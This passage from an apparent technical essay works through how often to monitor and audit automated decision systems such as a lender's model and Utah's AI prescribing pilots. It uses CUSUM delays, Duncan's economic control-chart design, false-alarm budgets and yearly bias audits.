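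The lender also has to check that the old baseline still applies. A new model may have a different normal harm rate, and tighter lending rules after the alarm may have changed who applies. Data from the faulty period must not enter the new baseline, or the monitor will treat part of the fault as normal. If no available system would do better, as in a recession, the lender may decide to tolerate a higher harm rate. The people who set the original limit should make that decision, not an analyst who wants to close the alarm.

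## How often to check as decision volume grows

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, lists the right cadence for monitoring as an open question, drawing on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring must be literally continuous, and whether checks should follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by events. They had no agreed rule for when to re-evaluate a system.

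How often the lender should check depends largely on what limits its monitoring. If it learns every outcome immediately, a program can test the data as often as the lender wants. If reviewers can read only 500 files a day, extra checks add little. If each check is an audit that costs thousands of dollars, the lender has to weigh that cost against the harm. The lender's figures below are worked examples based on assumed costs and fault rates, not published results. The shift is again from 1% to 2%.

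### Outcomes known at once

A CUSUM needs about ln(ARL)/D decisions to detect a shift, where D is the evidence in one decision, 0.00391 for the lender. With V decisions a day, one false alarm a year means an ARL of 365 × V. If δ is the rise in the harm rate, here 0.01, then

excess harm before the alarm ≈ δ × ln(365 × V) / D

Volume enters only through its logarithm, so it hardly matters:

| Decisions a day | Detection delay | Delay in clock time | Excess harm with the CUSUM | Excess harm with perfect quarterly audits |
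|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,860 decisions | 9.3 hours | 39 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 4,450 decisions | 64 minutes | 44 | 45,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,040 decisions | 7 minutes | 50 | 450,000 |

When the lender grows from 100,000 to 1,000,000 decisions a day and keeps the same audit interval, the harm grows tenfold. With a CUSUM, the same growth adds six harmful decisions, because the lender has to raise the limit slightly to keep false alarms to one a year.

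This only works if the program tests more often as decision volume grows. An hourly test adds an average wait of half an hour, which allows 21 extra harmful decisions at 100,000 decisions a day. At a million a day it allows 208, four times as many as occur during detection itself. If the lender instead runs the test after every 1,000 decisions, the wait adds about five harmful decisions at any volume. That means testing every 14 minutes at 100,000 decisions a day and every 86 seconds at a million. Where more frequent tests carry no penalty, the lender should therefore schedule them by number of decisions rather than by the hour.

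People don't respond to alarms faster when decision volume grows. Each hour between the alarm and the rollback adds 42 harmful decisions at the lower volume and 417 at the higher one, so growth strengthens the case for an automatic rollback.

A wrong baseline also causes more trouble as decision volume grows. If the true normal rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the interval between false alarms shrinks from the earlier five weeks to less than three weeks at a million decisions a day.

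### A fixed number of reviews

If the lender instead depends on its 500 reviews a day, the CUSUM needs about 3,100 reviews, or 6.2 days, at one false alarm a year. That delay is the same whether the system makes 100,000 decisions a day or a million, so excess harm rises tenfold, from 6,200 to 62,000.

Call the number of reviews needed N, the number of reviews a day n, and the fraction of decisions reviewed f = n/V. The alarm takes N/n days, and the system makes δV extra harmful decisions on each of them, so

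excess harm before the alarm ≈ δV × N/n = δN / f

When N is 3,100, δN is 31. Reviewing one decision in 200 then gives an excess harm of 31 × 200 = 6,200, and reviewing one in 2,000 gives 62,000. Excess harm is only roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of decisions reviewed, because N rises slowly with the number of reviews in a year. If the lender kept reviewing one decision in 200 as it grew, it would read 5,000 files a day and excess harm would rise to about 7,400. Keeping excess harm at 6,200 would require reading about 6,000 files a day, which would take some 130 full-time reviewers instead of eleven.

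Grades from a language model don't solve this. In the earlier example, combining them with 500 reviews left a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. At ten times the volume, the model can grade ten times as many decisions, but the standard error stays at 0.40 points because almost all of it comes from the 500 reviews.

Testing after every review instead of once a day also helps little, saving at most half a day out of more than six. It has no downside, so the lender may as well do it, but only more or better reviews would make a large difference.

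### Labels that arrive late

Label delay adds a wait that no choice of cadence can shorten. If L is the label delay and T the interval between looks, both in days, and n now counts the labels that arrive each day, then

excess harm before the alarm ≈ δV × (L + N/n + T/2)

For missed first instalments, L is about 30 days, so growth to a million decisions a day raises the harm before the first informative label from 30,000 decisions to 300,000. Checking hourly instead of daily saves less than half a day out of the 30.

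Even a weak signal helps far more if it arrives sooner. Suppose a proxy is available immediately but carries a hundredth of the evidence per decision. At 100,000 decisions a day, detection takes 4.4 days, during which the system makes about 4,400 extra harmful decisions. At a million a day, detection takes 12 hours, and the number of extra harmful decisions rises only to about 5,000. Higher volume can make up for weak evidence, but it doesn't make delayed evidence arrive sooner, so a growing lender should put more effort into finding fast proxies.

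The calculation assumes that the proxy responds to the fault, but input-based proxies may not. Because each decision provides so little evidence, a small error in the proxy's baseline could also outweigh the signal. The lender still needs the slow labels to check that the proxy tracks harm.

### When each look is expensive

Some looks need people. An audit may take a team a week to draw files, interview staff and write up findings. Let c be the cost of one such look, λ the average number of harmful shifts per day, and k the cost of one harmful decision. If looks come every T days, they cost c/T a day. A shift begins, on average, halfway between two looks, so each one causes δVT/2 extra harmful decisions. The total cost per day is

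c/T + λVδk × T/2

Making T longer reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero, −c/T² + λVδk/2 = 0, gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c / (λVδk))

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, a harmful shift occurs every 180 days, and the lender counts each harmful decision as $50.

| Decisions a day | Best interval | Looks a year | Excess harm per shift | Cost of looks and harm per decision |
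|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 38 days | 10 | 1,900 | 10.5 cents |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 30 | 6,000 | 3.3 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 days | 96 | 19,000 | 1.1 cents |

A hundredfold increase in volume calls for ten times as many checks. Harm per shift also grows tenfold, much more than with the CUSUM but much less than with a fixed interval. The cost per decision falls, so a large lender can afford more frequent audits than a small one.

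The interval doesn't have to be exact. Checking twice as often as is optimal, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. A fourfold error in k changes the interval by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of the cost of a harmful decision is good enough. At 100,000 decisions a day, however, quarterly audits are too far from the best interval, and their total cost is 3.8 times the minimum.

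The same reasoning applies to the size of the review team. If a review costs $10, the cheapest number of reviews a day is

n = √(λVδkN / $10)

which is about 290 at 100,000 decisions a day and 950 at a million. The lender's 500 reviews would be the cheapest choice if it valued a harmful decision at about $145. An organisation can use the formula in this direction to see what its present staffing implies about the people it harms.

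### Duncan's control charts

The trade-off is an old one in manufacturing. The statistician A. J. Duncan published the first full economic design of a control chart in 1956. He chose the sample size, the interval and the alarm limit together, so as to minimise the total cost of sampling, false alarms and defective output. Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, extend his model and give a first approximation for the interval. In the lender's terms it is

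T = √((c + αY) / (λVδk × (1/p − 1/2)))

where α is the chance that a look raises a false alarm, Y is what a false alarm costs, and p is the chance that a look detects a shift that is present. If p is 1 and false alarms cost nothing, this is the square-root rule.

Murthy and Rambabu applied their full model to iron castings. For one product, the cheapest plan was to inspect 28 castings every 80 minutes and raise an alarm at 2.14 standard deviations. It cost 175 rupees an hour, compared with 204 for a plan with 30 castings every hour and limits at three standard deviations. The two plans have similar sample sizes and intervals, so most of the saving probably came from the tighter limit. For a second product, the best plan was to inspect 32 castings every 23 minutes, which reduced the cost from 119 to 79 rupees. Murthy and Rambabu also found that the design was fairly insensitive to errors in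 the estimated costs, which fits the flat minimum in the lender's case.

The simple rule for the lender assumes that every audit finds any fault that is present. If an audit has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the lender should audit every 6.9 days instead of every 12, and even then a shift causes about 10,400 extra harmful decisions instead of 6,000. The formula also assumes that each audit's chance of success does not depend on the results of earlier audits. That assumption fails when auditors share the system's error, as Michigan's staff did, and no audit interval can compensate.

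The rule is also an approximation that works when a shift is unlikely between checks. At 10,000 decisions a day, an exact calculation gives 41 days and the rule gives 38, and the difference is smaller at higher volumes. Real shifts vary in size, but Murthy and Rambabu report that Duncan and others found that a single average shift closely approximates the mixture.

A more doubtful assumption is that the rate of shifts doesn't depend on volume. A lender may grow tenfold by adding products, regions and software. If this makes harmful shifts ten times as frequent, the best interval between checks falls from 12 days to 1.2, in inverse proportion to volume rather than to its square root.

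Duncan's model treats shifts as equally likely at any moment. In software, they cluster around updates, so a constant interval wastes audits in quiet periods. A thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), uses the model to switch to a different interval when the rate of shifts changes. Suppose that for some weeks after a major release the lender expects a harmful shift every 20 days instead of every 180. The rate is nine times as high, so the interval should be a third as long, or four days. Other variable-interval charts shorten the interval when the latest result is close to the limit. The lender similarly doubles its daily sample when a score is above its lower limit.

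### A false-alarm budget per review or per year

The lender also has to choose whether to allow one false alarm a year or one per fixed number of decisions. As volume grows, the second rule allows more false alarms each year.

Ramdas describes both with the idea of a clock, which measures how much of the false-alarm budget a monitor has used so far. A calendar clock advances by one in every period. An exposure clock advances only when the monitor collects an observation. If a monitor follows the exposure clock and has alarm limit b, then, as long as nothing has changed,

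P(false alarm before monitoring ends) ≤ expected number of observations / b

The lender may adapt its sampling to past observations, as long as it decides whether to take each new observation before seeing it. The clock can also advance further for observations that take more resources to collect.

Counting the budget in reviews suits irregular reviewing. If the reviewers take two weeks off, no files come in and the monitor uses no budget. If a suspicious score doubles the daily sample, the budget runs down twice as fast until the sample returns to normal. The earlier two-level scheme, with its weekly false alarms at the lower limit, adds about 21,000 reviews a year to the usual 182,500. With a limit of 182,500 reviews, the lender would use up a year's budget in about eleven months, which it could easily overlook if it thinks only in calendar time.

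The exposure clock also suits organisations whose capacity to investigate grows with their volume. Suppose two banks adopt the same limit, an average of at most one false alarm per 182,500 reviews. A bank that reviews 50 files a day gets a false alarm at most once in ten years on average, while one that reviews 5,000 a day may get one about every five weeks. This is reasonable if the larger bank has a hundred times as many analysts.

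A calendar budget is better for most organisations because they don't hire analysts in proportion to decisions. Suppose the lender learns every outcome immediately and still allows one false alarm per 36.5 million decisions as it grows to a million decisions a day. It could then get ten false alarms a year. Returning to one a year would add only 51 seconds to the detection delay, which means six more harmful decisions per shift. Few managers would accept nine more false alarms a year to avoid those six decisions.

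### Utah's prescribing pilots

Regulators have begun to tie oversight to volume as well as to dates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes directly, and a physician checks every case afterwards, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

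Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News reports that second-stage reviews are "at least weekly".

Counting patients makes sense because evidence accumulates with cases rather than weeks, but 100 patients provide little evidence. Assuming one prescription per patient, a system that physicians agree with only 90% of the time would still reach the 95% target about once in 17 attempts. A system with 96% agreement, a level the company reports exceeding in earlier use, would miss the target about one time in five. The evidence on adverse events is even weaker, since 500 patients without a serious one are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about one in 170.

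The 10% sample is a better design than a fixed number of reviews, because the fraction reviewed stays the same as the service grows. Suppose the system issues 20 prescriptions a day and a fault doubles the share that physicians disagree with, from 4% to 8%. A CUSUM with one false alarm a year would need about 400 reviews to detect the change, which would take nearly seven months. By then, about 160 more patients than usual would have received a prescription that a physician would change. At 200 prescriptions a day, the delay falls to four weeks and the number of additional patients affected rises only to about 220.

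The monthly schedule is less suited to growth. If physicians read the sample in one batch at the end of each month, the average wait of half a month adds 12 such prescriptions at the lower volume and 120 at the higher one.

Utah has used similar stages for systems that renew prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes one pilot that requires physicians to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then samples about 10% at random. Counting by class keeps good results with common drugs from masking poor results with a rare one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a similar plan for the company Legion, with 250 psychiatric renewals reviewed beforehand and 1,000 reviewed afterward, followed by continued sampling and audits after incidents.

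Reporting can also follow a calendar alongside these counts. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the schedule for companies in its health AI programme includes monthly data and meetings, quarterly reports, and a yearly report by the eleventh month. Companies can report adverse events at any time. The public quarterly report must compare how often the AI disagrees with reviewers to how often human reviewers disagree with one another. This baseline is useful because 5% disagreement means little if two physicians also disagree in 5% of cases.

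Utah watches the pilot but leaves the daily work to the company, Nolla Health. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and states that the permission is not an endorsement.

Loosening review in stages works well for catching a system that was faulty from the start. It protects less against a fault that appears later, as does an SPRT that has accepted the normal rate and stopped. A major update in the eighth month would reach patients while physicians were reading only one prescription in ten. Returning to an earlier stage after each major update would restore that protection.

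### Yearly audits and audits after a change

New York City schedules its bias audits by calendar time alone. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year (Facchini 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*). The European Union's AI Act instead requires a conformity assessment and continuing post-market monitoring for high-risk systems, and the provider has to work out how often to check.

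At the lender's assumed costs, a yearly audit would be the cheapest choice for a system that makes about 370 decisions a day. This figure comes from the exact calculation because the square-root rule is inaccurate over such a long interval. Hiring tools have different costs, and many employers make fewer than 370 decisions a day. For a tool that screens thousands of applicants a day, a yearly audit seems too infrequent unless the tool is also monitored in another way.

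Facchini tested whether an audit result stays true for a year. He had language models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He ran the audit in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026, making 248,400 model calls in total. By the second audit, the providers had retired two of the four models in the first audit and withdrawn another from the route he used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

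The preference persisted in every model at every date. A year-old audit would therefore have identified the bias but misstated its size, and the model it tested would usually no longer have been available. The study covers one task and few models, so it can't show how quickly audits of other systems go out of date.

Facchini concludes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that providers should have to announce such changes and label every response with the version that produced it. Providers now promise between zero and six months' notice, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they did not give the notice they had promised. An organisation that rents its model may therefore not know when an audit is due. It can detect a change by sending the model the same test cases every day, much as Li uses anchors to detect a change in a grader.

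For the lender, the value of auditing after each update depends on how often it updates. Assume that half of its harmful shifts come from updates and that an audit straight after each update finds them at once. The regular audits then have to catch only the other half, and their best interval lengthens from 12 to 17 days. At 100,000 decisions a day, this saves about $360,000 a year, enough to pay for 18 post-update audits, so auditing every update is worthwhile if the lender updates monthly but not if it updates weekly. At a million decisions a day, the saving would pay for 56 audits, enough to cover weekly updates. When the saving doesn't cover an audit after every update, the lender could reserve full audits for major updates and run minor ones through a few hundred test cases.

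Event-triggered checks can't replace scheduled ones, because some changes don't set off a trigger. For example, a recession can begin and borrowers' circumstances can deteriorate for months without any change to the software.

### What audits can find

A monitor tests only the measures that somebody chose in advance. Participants in the NIST workshops named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are already available, as an obstacle. An auditor can ask about harms that nobody has been counting, such as when applicants abandon a confusing form and so never receive a decision.

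Monitors that detect changes from a baseline miss errors that were already in it. If one badly written rule accounts for 400 of the lender's normal 1,000 harmful decisions a day, it will never cause an alarm. An auditor who reads the files and questions the rule could prevent 146,000 harmful decisions a year. An outsider is more likely to question it than a colleague who applies it every day. Auditors can also inspect code that isn't running yet, such as Knight's dormant Power Peg function.

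Another advantage is that an auditor can run controlled experiments by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, as Facchini did with founders. Any systematic difference must then come from the name, whereas a gap in approval rates between real groups could have several causes. The invented cases may not resemble real ones, though, so a paired test can show that a bias exists without measuring how many people it has affected.

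Auditors can test the monitor too, by inserting artificial faults and checking that the alarm reaches somebody with the authority to act.

A good monitor lets the lender run expensive audits less often. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful shifts, audits only have to find the remaining tenth, which occur once every 1,800 days on average. The square-root rule then gives an audit interval of 38 days instead of 12. To estimate the share that the monitor catches, the lender has to record every harmful shift that an audit finds and check whether the monitor had raised an alarm about it.
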